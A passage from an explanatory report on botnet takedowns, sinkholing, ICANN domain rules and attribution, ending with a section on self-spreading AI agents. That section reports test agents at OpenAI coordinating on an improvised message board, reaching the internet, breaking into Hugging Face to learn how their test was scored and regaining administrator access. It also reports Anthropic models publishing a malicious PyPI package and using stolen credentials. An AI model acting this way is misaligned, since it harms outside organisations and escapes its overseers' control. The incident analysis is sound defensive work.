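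*Unplugging PlugX*, presented at a security conference by Aimé and Meslay (2024), reports that between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses contacted the PlugX server each day. Over six months, 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries did so, but some addresses change daily, so this total is a poor guide to the number of infected computers. PlugX encrypted its messages with a two-part key. One part was in the program, where researchers could read it, and the server supplied the other. PlugX did not check commands for a signature, so anyone who bought the server's address for $7 could have given orders to all these machines.

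Sekoia developed two ways to remove the worm. The first used PlugX's built-in command to delete itself, which a single reply from the server could trigger, but it left infected flash drives untouched. The second took six replies to install and run a small program written by Sekoia. This program also cleaned a flash drive if one was plugged in, by deleting the malware and moving the owner's files back where they belonged. Aimé and Meslay called the second method "very intrusive".

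Sekoia didn't want to decide alone whether to alter computers around the world, so it left the choice to national authorities, who supplied lists of the networks they wanted cleaned. The lists were necessary because a computer in one country can reach the internet through another, according to The Record. French authorities started removals in July 2024. Of the 34 countries that asked for Sekoia's records, 22 were interested in removal and ten carried it out, mostly with the self-delete command, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*.

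By Sekoia's final count, the sinkhole sent 59,475 removal messages to only 5,539 addresses, about 6% of the addresses that contacted the server on a single day (The Hacker News, 2024). Sekoia said the number was low because the worst-affected countries had not taken part and some participants had listed only a few networks. Each address received nearly 11 messages on average, so many addresses must have had several infected computers behind them, or computers that caught the worm again.

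In the United States, the FBI tested the self-delete command and then used it under nine successive court warrants between August 2024 and 3 January 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that this removed the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, according to Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025), but many of those were probably the same computers with changing addresses. The department named the Chinese group it held responsible, but the command didn't depend on knowing who was behind the malware.

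### Changing a computer without asking its owner

The main argument for remote removal is that the alternative, warning owners, works badly. A warning has to reach the owner, and the owner has to act on it. In the median country, nearly two-thirds of the computers infected with Conficker at the start of a year were still infected at the end. Infected computers can also harm other people, and a stranger could have taken over an abandoned botnet cheaply, as the PlugX address shows. Most owners would surely agree to the removal if anyone could ask them.

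But nobody asked the American owners of computers infected with PlugX for permission. SecurityWeek notes that they didn't know about the operation while it was under way, and the FBI arranged for their internet providers to tell them. In 2011 the FBI had obtained written consent before uninstalling Coreflood. An owner can reasonably object that the police changed a private computer without consent, and that no test covers every machine that will run the command. A failure that is a nuisance on a home computer could be dangerous on a hospital machine.

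There is little evidence of such harm so far, but that is only weak evidence that none occurred. The 24 Coreflood victims knew what was happening and could watch for problems, but someone whose computer misbehaved after the PlugX removal would have had no reason to connect the two. Silent removal also deletes the clearest sign that a stranger had access to the computer, so an owner who never receives the notice won't know to change passwords or check what was stolen.

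The strength of the objection to changing computers without their owners' consent depends on what defenders change. Coreflood's stop command had only a temporary effect. PlugX's self-delete command, built by the malware's own developers, removed the malware, and the FBI confirmed beforehand that it left other files alone. Sekoia's second method ran new code and rearranged the owner's files, which is much harder to justify without consent. Removal seems to be worth the intrusion if the command has been tested, a court has approved it and owners are notified promptly. Notification is the weakest of these safeguards because it relies on the same kind of letters from internet providers that Conficker's victims ignored.

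Removing the malware also doesn't prevent reinfection. A cleaned computer catches PlugX again when its owner opens the same infected flash drive, even if the drive has been in a drawer for years. The worm also infects computers on networks with no internet connection, where commands from the sinkhole can't reach it.

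## Who may take over a domain name when no culprit has been named?

The FBI needed court warrants to delete PlugX because deleting it changed other people's computers. Taking over a domain name does not change those computers, but it can still hurt someone who has no connection to the malware and uses the name for a website or email.

Defenders need evidence about the code and the domain name, not about the author. They have to show that the malware looks up the name and find out whether somebody already holds it. Ideally, they also know what the program does when it gets a response from that domain. Knowing who wrote Conficker would not have corrected a list of domain names that researchers had computed with the wrong rounding.

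Who may act on that proof depends mainly on whether the name is free and who controls it.

| | Buying a free name | Blocking by registries | Court order against unnamed defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | WannaCry | Conficker | Waledac, Coreflood |
| Who decides | The buyer | Each registry | A judge |
| Evidence needed | None | A list that the registry believes comes from the malware | Sworn evidence that the names serve the malware and that it causes harm |
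| Speed | Minutes | Days to arrange, then routine | Time to prepare the case, then a day or more |
| Names within reach | Free names | Free names, and registered ones if the registry's rules allow it | Both, where the court has authority |
| Check on error | None beforehand | The registry's own review | A judge, who at first hears only one side |

### Buying a name without giving a reason

A registrar sells an unregistered domain name to the first person who pays, without asking for a reason. Hutchins learned what WannaCry's domain did only in the evening, after he had bought it, according to MalwareTech. If an official had required him to explain what the domain did before approving the purchase, the worm would have kept spreading until the evening. But without such a check, nobody would have stopped him from buying a name that triggered the damage.

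The same freedom helps criminals. Srizbi's operators recovered their botnet's domain names by buying them the day after FireEye stopped paying.

A buyer may also have to convince the police that he is a defender. Infected computers contact a sinkhole as they would a criminal's command server, so the traffic alone doesn't show whether a defender or a criminal runs it. Hutchins thanked Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for helping to make sure that nobody mistook his sinkholes for criminal servers.

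TechCrunch reported two years after the outbreak that French police had made this mistake and seized two of the servers. Hutchins's post doesn't mention a seizure, but he published it less than a day after registering the domain, so the police may have acted later. The story is plausible, though confirmation from the police or the hosting company would make it much stronger.

### Registries that need permission to help

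A registry can withhold thousands of names at once, but pointing them at a sinkhole is harder. CENTR, the association of European country registries, explains in *ICANN85* (2026) that the registry of a generic domain such as .com must register names through an accredited registrar, and that ICANN charges a fee for every name created.

In late January 2009, Rodney Joffe of Neustar asked ICANN to drop the fee for Conficker's domain names. ICANN had never received such a request, according to The Rendon Group. It agreed, and later waived the fees for all Conficker registrations. Piscitello adds that ICANN's managers agreed to consider treating the worm as a special case, so that registries could keep registering names until 1 April without breaching their contracts.

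ICANN and the registries then turned this improvised arrangement into a procedure, the Expedited Registry Security Request. A registry reports a present or imminent threat and asks ICANN to exempt it from a particular contract term for as long as the response takes. In August 2021 ICANN opened the procedure to registrars and renamed it the Security Response Waiver (ICANN, 2022).

ICANN's *Security Response Waiver (SRW) Requests for Registrars* says that ICANN will answer in writing within 15 days of receiving all the necessary information, or sooner if the registrar marks the request as urgent. At Conficker's early rate of 500 names a day, a 15-day wait would have left 7,500 names open. More usefully, a registrar may act first and ask for a retroactive waiver. ICANN may check the facts with police or a security researcher, but the published steps don't include hearing from anyone who holds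 one of the names.

Registries have seldom used the procedure. ICANN's *Expedited Registry Security Request Process* lists four requests in 2019, covering about 5,600 names, and four in 2020, covering about 1,600. ICANN refused none of them. That could mean registries ask only when they have a strong case or that ICANN rarely refuses, but eight requests are too few to tell which.

### Country registries and the cost of one day

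ICANN could waive its own fees and contract terms, but it could not waive national law. When it contacted the country registries about Conficker C, some replied that they first had to consider domestic regulations. A few concluded that registering the names as the Working Group wanted would break those regulations, and in several other countries the law was unclear. One registry accused ICANN of "threatening" it, which the Rendon Group attributes to a misunderstanding.

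The sources differ on which names some registries would block only with a court order. In the Rendon Group's account, these registries wanted an order before blocking a name that somebody had already registered. Piscitello writes that certain registries would not block the names on their list without an order, which seems to include unregistered names. Requiring an order for registered names protects existing customers, but requiring one for every name on the list would have stopped a registry from taking part in any fast response.

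Piscitello warns that when the list of domain names changes daily, even a one-day wait for a court order can hinder the defence. Suppose defenders apply on 1 April to block that day's names, and a judge signs the order on 2 April. By then the infected computers have moved on to a new list, and the malware's author has had a full day to use the old one.

Once defenders have the algorithm, they can avoid most of this delay by computing a year's names and putting them all in one application. The delay then matters mainly at the start. The Rendon Group reports that for Conficker C, the Working Group had less than three weeks to coordinate with over a hundred countries. That would hardly have been enough time for a court case in each.

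### Suing people whose names nobody knows

Defenders usually go to court when the attacker already holds the names or a registry won't act without an order. American courts let a plaintiff sue unidentified people under the placeholder name John Doe. In February 2010 Microsoft used this method against Waledac, the spam program that Conficker E had installed the year before. Microsoft sued 27 John Does in a federal court in Virginia, and the court ordered VeriSign, the registry for .com, to cut off 277 domain names. The company later brought similar suits over other botnets, including Necurs in 2020.

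The plaintiff doesn't have to identify anyone, but it has to give sworn evidence that the malware uses the domain names and that this harms the plaintiff. It usually also asks the court to act before the defendants hear of the case, because they could move the botnet to new servers if warned. A federal restraining order granted without notice lasts at most 14 days unless the court extends it. The plaintiff then has to try to notify the defendants, for example through the contact details they gave the registrar, so that they can object at a hearing. A botnet's operator is unlikely to attend, so the hearing is more useful to a bystander whose domain name was included by mistake.

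A court order binds only people and companies within the court's authority. This is why Microsoft's order against Necurs covered only the American registries.

Court orders also expire. ICANN's issue report describes an operation against the criminal network Avalanche that ran from 2016 to 2019 and involved more than 40 registries around the world. Each year the police had to go back to court for authority over the coming year's names, then send the new orders to the cooperating registries, even though neither the algorithm nor the reason for blocking its output had changed. But the yearly return lets a judge ask whether the blocking is still necessary, which nobody outside the Conficker Working Group was in a position to do in that case.

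### Names that already belong to somebody

Conficker's formula generated domain names without checking whether they were already in use, so some belonged to real organisations. On 2 March 2009 the security company Sophos reported that infected computers would contact a domain owned by Southwest Airlines on 13 March. Sophos feared that the traffic could slow the airline's website or make it unreachable.

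A million computers infected with variant B, each trying its list every two hours, would have sent the domain 12 million requests a day, or about 140 a second. Southwest pointed the domain at one of the Working Group's sinkholes the next day. The airline would have had this problem even if nobody had been fighting the worm, and solving it took only a warning and the owner's cooperation.

Innocent owners of obscure websites had less protection than a famous airline. Members of the group researched each registered name, and if they couldn't confirm that a site was legitimate, the registrar or registry took it down. Although the group was formed to fight one worm, it also had sites removed for spreading other malware or spam, which happened "surprisingly often", according to the Rendon Group.

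The Rendon Group reports that very few owners of legitimate sites complained and that the Working Group restored those sites quickly. But complaints are a poor measure of mistakes, because an owner who found a site down may not have known that the Working Group existed, and an owner who had stopped looking after a site may not have noticed. Some analysts say that the authorities in China took over names that already had owners without researching them first.

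Some European country registries ask the holder to confirm the registration details, and they suspend the name if the holder doesn't correct them. This way they don't have to judge the website. CENTR notes that this doesn't work for every kind of abuse. In a case involving an illegal marketplace under .rs, Serbia's domain, the holder readily answered the registry's questions, and the registry suspended the name only after the public prosecutor's office had obtained an order.

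A judge's approval doesn't rule out harm to bystanders either. In June 2014 a federal court in Nevada let Microsoft take over more than 20 domains belonging to No-IP. This company gives customers names under its domains, such as maria.no-ip.example, so that they can reach home computers whose numerical addresses keep changing. Criminals were using some of these names to control two families of malware. Microsoft planned to block the criminals' names and keep the others working, but its servers couldn't handle the traffic, and many legitimate customers lost their connections. No-IP said millions of users were affected, while Microsoft acknowledged a technical error. No-IP got its domains back within days, and the two companies settled in July.

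Unlike in the Waledac suit, Microsoft named two men it accused of writing and spreading the malware, and it also sued the company behind No-IP. Identifying the men did not protect No-IP's other customers from the outage. Microsoft could have caused it even after correctly identifying every domain name the criminals used, because the outage depended on whether Microsoft's servers could carry everyone else's traffic.

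ICANN's issue report warns that suspending a domain shared by many people can disable hundreds of thousands of legitimate names under it. The names that Conficker generated were much safer to block because most were unregistered.

### What ICANN's contracts require since 2024

The registries that blocked Conficker's names did so voluntarily. Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars and the registries of generic domains to act promptly when they have evidence that someone is using a name for malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to a false website) or spam that delivers any of these. The contracts set no deadline in hours, because a hacked website needs a different response from a name that a criminal registered.

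In the first year of the new rules, ICANN opened 330 investigations, which led directly to action against nearly 10,000 malicious domains. It closed at least 70% of complaints without investigating a registrar or registry, many of them because they lacked evidence.

These duties would not have helped much against Conficker. They apply once somebody has registered a name and is using it for abuse, but defenders who register names preemptively must act earlier. A registry that ignored a list of next month's botnet names would apparently not break the new rules. Country registries, which controlled nearly all of Conficker C's endings, have no such contract with ICANN.

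For algorithmically generated names, registries have only a voluntary framework, which they wrote with the public safety group that advises ICANN on behalf of governments. It describes the two methods the Working Group used, reserving the names or sinkholing them. Botterman (2021), writing as chair of ICANN's board, described the waiver procedure as useful. Nearly five years later, CENTR was still asking ICANN to make that procedure faster and simpler.

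The NetBeacon Institute, which works on domain abuse, has proposed a more ambitious arrangement. Police would send ICANN their evidence or court order once. ICANN would check it, pass the list of names to every registry concerned, and supply any waivers the registries needed to act on it without breaching their contracts. This would avoid the delay of approaching registries one by one, but it would also give ICANN a part in deciding which names to block, and ICANN has always described its role as narrow.

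In December 2025, ICANN's staff recommended that the community first deal with generated names through non-binding good practice, which it could agree on more quickly than a rule. Most commenters also wanted binding policy later. On 11 December, the council that makes policy for generic domains started two other projects instead (ICANN, 2026). One concerns automated tools for registering names in bulk. The other would require a registrar that finds one abusive name to check the customer's other names.

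The second project is further along. ICANN published a first report on it in August 2026, and CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals* describes a 40-day comment period. The final report is due in September 2027, according to ICANN's *At-Large Workspace on DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP 1*. The rule could help a little against botnets. If an operator registered five generated names from one account and a defender reported the first, the registrar would have to look at the other four. It would not affect the thousands of names the operator had not yet registered.

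### Fast action without a regulator

The argument for informal action in early 2009 is that if the registries had waited for a government to authorise them, Conficker's author would probably have reached millions of computers first. The author was releasing new versions within weeks, and no public body was ready to take charge. Police agencies from several countries had people on the Working Group's mailing lists, but the agencies were unable or unwilling to contribute formally.

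Piscitello also argues against replacing volunteers with a formal organisation, because some registries would refuse to cooperate with it, just as they refused in 2009, and some capable people could not join it for legal, political or personal reasons. He prefers formal arrangements that support the volunteers.

However, nobody had given the Working Group the power to take down a website. The Rendon Group concedes that some might question the Working Group's authority to do this "without any regulatory oversight", and replies that taking down domains was essential to containing the botnet. That is a good reason to have acted, but it doesn't answer the objection, because it leaves open who should judge what is essential, and for whom. Several members worked for companies that sold security products or competed with one another, and a domain owner who disagreed could appeal only to the people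 who had made the decision.

The lack of records makes the objection stronger. Piscitello writes that nobody formally tracked or audited the group's actions, and that probably nobody could have listed everyone the members had shared information with. The claim that wrongful takedowns were rare therefore depends largely on the memory of the people responsible for them. One security expert told Piscitello that people get some leeway the first time they break the rules, but that a single mistake the next time would attract far more attention.

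The objection is weak when a registry withholds a random string of letters that nobody has registered, because nobody loses a website and the registry can release the name if the list turns out to be wrong. It seems reasonable to let registries act at once in such cases, as long as they keep a record that outsiders can check later.

The rules for taking a name away from its holder still have a gap. ICANN's issue report finds no standard way for owners to ask a registrar or registry to review a suspension. A group representing non-commercial users wants registrars to investigate before they suspend a name, consider milder measures, and tell the owner what they did, why and at whose request. The NetBeacon Institute has proposed that owners at least be able to submit evidence and have someone review it.

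Defenders can often use a milder measure for generated names. Computers infected with Conficker A or B tried each name only on the day for which the formula produced it, so defenders needed to control it for about a day. A registrar could ask the owner to redirect the name for that day, as Southwest did with its name, and suspend it briefly only if the owner didn't answer.

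## What does identifying the author add?

When a registry withholds a botnet's domain names, the malware's author remains free and can change the program, as Conficker's author did, or build a new botnet, as Emotet's operators did within a year. The argument against relying on blocking is that it only delays the next attack by the same people. The authorities need a name to arrest the author or freeze the author's money, and without arrests, future authors have little to fear.

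WannaCry is a good example. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* (2018), prosecutors allege that one North Korean team damaged thousands of computers at Sony Pictures in November 2014 and stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016. They also link the team to two earlier versions of WannaCry. By the time Hutchins registered the domain, the group had been active for at least two and a half years. If police could have arrested its members after the Sony attack, WannaCry might not have happened.

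But the FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the Sony attack within a month, before the bank theft and the worm. Naming the country did not prevent either, because the people responsible were out of reach.

### Who wrote Conficker?

KrebsOnSecurity reported that Microsoft's $250,000 reward for information leading to the conviction of Conficker's authors was still outstanding in June 2011, more than two years after the company offered it.

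That month, police in the United States and several other countries acted against sellers of scareware, which uses false virus warnings to get people to pay for worthless software. *Department of Justice Disrupts International Cybercrime Rings Distributing Scareware* (2011) announced charges against two people from Latvia and the seizure of more than 40 computers, servers and bank accounts. News reports mentioned Conficker, which could suggest that police had caught the worm's authors.

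The operation targeted two separate rings. The Latvians had posed as an advertising agency to get an advertisement onto a newspaper's website, and CRN's *FBI Busts International Scareware Rings* puts the losses they caused at about $2 million. The other ring, the only one with a reported link to Conficker, had taken more than $72 million from up to 960,000 victims. Police had not yet arrested any of its members, according to Digital Trends' *FBI Coordinated Raids Take Down Scareware Scammers*.

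Even the link to Conficker was uncertain. Ukraine's security service said the ring had used the worm to install its scareware. The FBI's spokeswoman would say only that there were "indications" of this, and the US court records were sealed. KrebsOnSecurity also noticed that the security service had illustrated its announcement with a photograph it had used the previous autumn for a different case.

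*Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) mentions charges against Ukrainians and a Swede. In December 2012 a US court sentenced the Swede, who had processed card payments for the scareware ring, to four years in prison. His conviction proves that he took part in the fraud, but it doesn't show who wrote the worm, and no court is known to have convicted anyone of writing it.

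The code is stronger evidence than the raids that the worm's author was involved in scareware. Conficker C ran only programs signed with the author's private key, and in April 2009 it accepted variant E, which installed a fake antivirus product. Whoever held the key must have run that campaign or let someone else use the botnet for it.

An earlier clue is harder to interpret. Variant A told infected computers to download a file from TrafficConverter.biz, a site that paid people to distribute scareware. In 12 hours in November 2008, at least 179,000 internet addresses requested the file, but it apparently did not exist. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the author may have been working with the site, or the author or a competitor may have wanted to flood it with traffic or draw the police to it.

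The best-known theory about who wrote Conficker appeared in a 2019 New York Times article by the journalist Mark Bowden. When his book *Worm* came out in 2011, the description by its publisher, Grove Atlantic, said that experts did not know for sure what Conficker was for or where it came from. By 2019, as Bekker summarises the article, Bowden wrote that most experts attributed Conficker to Ukrainian criminals who wanted a platform for theft, though some still disagreed. His source was a December 2015 article in a journal that US government agencies circulate to a small number of readers with security clearances. In this account, the botnet grew far larger than its makers wanted and attracted so much attention that it became "too hot to use".

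That would explain why the author fell silent after variant E. It explains variant E itself less well, because the author released it six days after 1 April, when the worm was at its most conspicuous. Few people can check the journal article, and nobody has tested its claims in court. If the theory is right, the criminals gave up most of the botnet because they feared being identified, before anyone had publicly named them.

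Bowden's account also came more than ten years after the registries began blocking Conficker's names, and it did nothing for the computers that still had the worm. Bekker put their number at up to 500,000.

### From WannaCry's kill switch to a criminal charge

Hutchins registered WannaCry's domain on the day the outbreak began. Within days, security researchers noticed similarities to earlier North Korean malware, but official attribution took much longer. TechTarget's *Lazarus Group hacker charged in WannaCry, Sony attacks* (2018) gives the two dates for the complaint against the hacker.

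| Step | Date | Time since the kill switch |
|---|---|---|
| The US government publicly blames North Korea | December 2017 | 7 months |
| The FBI files a secret complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer | 8 June 2018 | 13 months |
| The Justice Department publishes the complaint, and the Treasury imposes sanctions on Park and his employer | 6 September 2018 | 16 months |
| The Justice Department announces charges against two more North Koreans | February 2021 | 3 years and 9 months |

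Investigators identified Park by combining evidence from WannaCry with evidence from the group's other attacks. They compared WannaCry's code with the group's other malware and found that the attackers had spread it through servers they had also used elsewhere. They then traced email and social media accounts, false names, and the accounts in which the group stored stolen passwords across all the attacks. Attribution can take years partly because this evidence builds up from one attack to the next. A defender facing a new worm on its first day has much less of it.

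Attributing WannaCry changed almost nothing for its victims. It didn't restore their files, and the worm's rapid spread had ended 16 months before the Justice Department named Park. Balsamo and Tucker reported in *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* that he was believed to be in North Korea. A trial was therefore unlikely, and the charges remain accusations.

The investigation was more useful to the group's other targets. The FBI told organisations how the attackers had targeted or broken into their networks, and gave security companies details of the accounts the group used. But a company can block those accounts without knowing Park's name, as long as it knows they belong to the same attackers. FireEye could likewise warn the SolarWinds victims when it knew the intruders only by a placeholder name.

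The charges don't seem to have deterred North Korea either. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyberattacks* (2021) added more thefts from banks and businesses to the case. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

### Takedowns and arrests compared

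Two cases can't show how arrests compare with takedowns in general. The best measurements come from a different crime, the sale of denial-of-service attacks by websites known as booters, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Police have tried several methods against booters, and researchers can count the attacks every week.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), used decoy servers that attackers mistake for machines they can misuse, and checked the results against the totals that booters publish to attract customers. They then modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019:

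expected attacks in a week = e^(constant + trend + season + effect of an event)

The trend was 0.010 a week, or growth of about 1%. An FBI operation in December 2018 had an effect of −0.393, and e^(−0.393) is 0.675, so there were about 32% fewer attacks than the model would otherwise have predicted. The researchers found five periods with a significant fall. The last column below multiplies each fall by its duration to show how many weeks' worth of normal attacks the event may have prevented.

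| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Normal weeks of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| A court sentences a man over vDOS, a booter (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police seize the domain of Webstresser, a large booter, and arrest its alleged administrators (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
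| A court sentences an author of the Mirai botnet, around the time of other actions (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| The FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

Collier and colleagues conclude that broad disruption works best and that arrests and sentences have a shorter effect. Their figures support this less clearly than one might expect, because the steepest fall followed a court case. They discount that fall because other events may have disrupted the market at the time and because the effect varied greatly between countries. But the effect of closing the HackForums section is also hard to isolate, since police arrested 34 people in an international action against booter users during those 13 weeks.

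The arrests that had no visible effect in the data are more informative. Police arrested two alleged operators of vDOS in September 2016 and two of another booter, LizardStresser, in October, and neither date matches one of the five falls. The method also tends to overstate the effect of the events it identifies, because the researchers first looked for unusual falls and then matched them to events. They call it "an open question" whether a takedown needs arrests to reinforce it.

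An arrest could at least keep an operator from reopening a seized site. Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, found that one of the booters seized in December 2018 had a spare domain, registered six months earlier. Within three days the site at that domain was among the million most visited in the world, and customers' old accounts still worked.

The newest of these studies, *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), covers a larger campaign, in which police seized 49 domains in December 2022 and 13 in May 2023. The researchers logged visits to the seized domains, much as a sinkhole does, and examined four sets of attack records.

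After the December seizures, 25 of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters that police seized in May came back. Attacks fell by 20% to 40% after the December seizures, but only for about six weeks, and the May seizures had no clear effect. The December figure may be too high, because attacks sometimes dip around Christmas. The reopened sites received 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals had before December, but attacks still recovered, presumably because customers went to other booters.

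Vu and colleagues can't isolate the effect of arrests either, because the December operation came with charges against six people in the United States and an arrest in Britain. But since 23 booters never returned, many of their operators probably gave up without being arrested. One operator wrote the next day that illegal income was "risky and unsustainable" and that more police action was coming.

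These results apply only partly to botnets. A booter's customer can look up the new address and carry on, but a computer infected with Conficker A could not look for a domain outside its list. Six weeks is therefore a poor guide to how long blocking lasts against a worm. The studies are better evidence of what happens when the people behind an attack stay free and can easily set up again.

The ransomware group LockBit is the best case for combining disruption with identifying the people responsible. In 2024 police seized its servers, and several governments sanctioned its administrators and partners. Sanctions require a named target, and they can make paying a ransom illegal. According to *Inside LockBit* (2025), the group's revenue fell by almost 80%, though it remained active. Nobody can say how much of the fall came from the sanctions rather than the seizures.

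### Which aims need a name

How much defenders need to know about an attacker depends on what they want to achieve.

| Aim | What they need to know |
|---|---|
| Stop this program now | Nothing about the author |
| Warn victims and clean their computers | Nothing about the author |
| Recognise the same group's next attack | Which attacks belong together; a placeholder name is enough |
| Deter other people | Whom to warn, with enough arrests elsewhere to make the warning credible |
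| Impose sanctions or bring charges | The name of a person or organisation |
| Punish the author or stop the next attack at its source | The name of a person whom police can reach |

Deterrence doesn't require police to identify every offender. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people who searched for booters (denial-of-service attacks for hire) that such attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising. The agency didn't know who would see the advertisements, but Britain had already jailed a booter operator, and a warning would be less credible in a country that never prosecuted anyone.

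Arresting an author can also give investigators information they could not get by blocking domain names. Three men who had written and used Mirai received light sentences in the United States because they helped identify other suspects and helped companies deal with attacks. Investigators got no such help from identifying Park, because nobody could question him.

Blocking domains can make a malware author harder to identify. An author who registers a domain leaves payment and contact details, even if they are false, and can't do so if defenders already hold every name. But leaving a name open on purpose would do more harm than good. Conficker's author presumably registered the names that the Working Group missed in March 2009, and no public identification is known to have come from those records. The missed names also let the author update more of the infected computers.

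## Would the same approach work against self-spreading AI agents?

A worm follows steps its author wrote in advance. An AI agent uses a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) to choose a step, runs it as a command, reads the result and chooses the next. A self-spreading agent would also copy itself to new computers. There has been no known outbreak of such agents on the scale of Conficker or WannaCry. But in July 2026 two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Their reports show how much outsiders could stop before anyone knew where the attacks came from.

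### Contained first, traced later

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion into part of the company's production systems. By then the company had closed the flaws the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they ran on or who operated them.

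The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that should have had no open internet access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI afterwards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Nobody had ordered the attack, so police would not have found a criminal with a motive.

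Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags scanning on OpenAI's research network; staff trace it to a test and let the test continue |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server for software packages; it takes the server offline and adds restrictions |
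| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and its repairs |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link to Hugging Face and stops the tests |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model mainly responsible and its relatives |
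| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version of the model and shuts it down |

Hugging Face's repairs protected only its own systems. On 19 July, six days after the break-in there ended, agents were still gaining control of more of OpenAI's research systems. Some of them ran on a different model, found material that earlier agents had left behind, and used it to regain administrator access. Hugging Face could not have stopped this, because the agents were running on OpenAI's computers.

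It is also unclear how much the repairs helped end the attack on Hugging Face itself. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which puts the attackers' last recorded action on the afternoon of 13 July (UTC). METR found that many of the agents' runs had stopped early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, so the attack may have weakened partly because fewer agents were running. The repairs closed the way back in, which would have mattered if OpenAI had started more runs.

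OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them, and this containment work helped to identify the source.

OpenAI (2026) made the connection public the next day, five days after Hugging Face's announcement. The US government, by contrast, took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry. But this comparison makes attribution look easier than it is, because OpenAI contacted Hugging Face itself, which an attacker trying to stay hidden would not have done. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from SANS Internet Storm Center, notes that Hugging Face could give only the victim's view and that OpenAI filled in the rest.

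Even when OpenAI's staff knew the source of the suspicious activity, they did not always see a need to stop it. On 27 June they already knew that it came from one of the company's own tests, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The main evidence about OpenAI's response is the company's own report, and METR did not examine that response.

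### A malicious package that ran on 15 systems

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

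In one of these incidents, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for software written in Python. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it. To stop it, PyPI only had to recognise that the package was harmful.

Removing the package prevented further downloads but did not undo what had already happened. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them. The package sent that company's credentials to a collection point, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic found the incident on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Of the three organisations, the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

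The package did not copy itself, so it was not a worm. But as with Shai-Hulud, the store's operator could stop the distribution without help, while the owners of stolen credentials still had to replace them, which they couldn't do until somebody told them about the theft.

### Where does the model run?

A defender needs to know where an AI agent's language model runs, because that largely determines who can switch the agent off. There are three main arrangements.

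In the simplest case, ordinary malware sends requests to a model that a company hosts. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, which used a model hosted on Hugging Face to write commands, then ran them on the victim's computer. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne counted 284 Hugging Face keys, codes that identify the account making a request, built into the malware. If Hugging Face revoked all but one, the malware could still use the last, much as Conficker could reconnect through a single domain name that defenders had missed. But one company controlled all 284 keys, and because the requests were written in advance, it could also search for their wording.

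In November 2025 Google described PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code so that antivirus programs wouldn't recognise it. PROMPTFLUX also tried to copy itself to USB drives and shared network folders, which brings it closer to a self-spreading agent. Google said it had disabled the accounts and other resources connected with it. Another attack, in August 2025, used AI assistants that programmers had already installed on their own computers. Closing the accounts used by those assistants would also cut off the victims.

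In the second arrangement, the agent runs inside a developer's own systems, as at OpenAI. If the developer notices, it can stop everything at once. Everyone else can only defend their own computers or close accounts the agent uses elsewhere.

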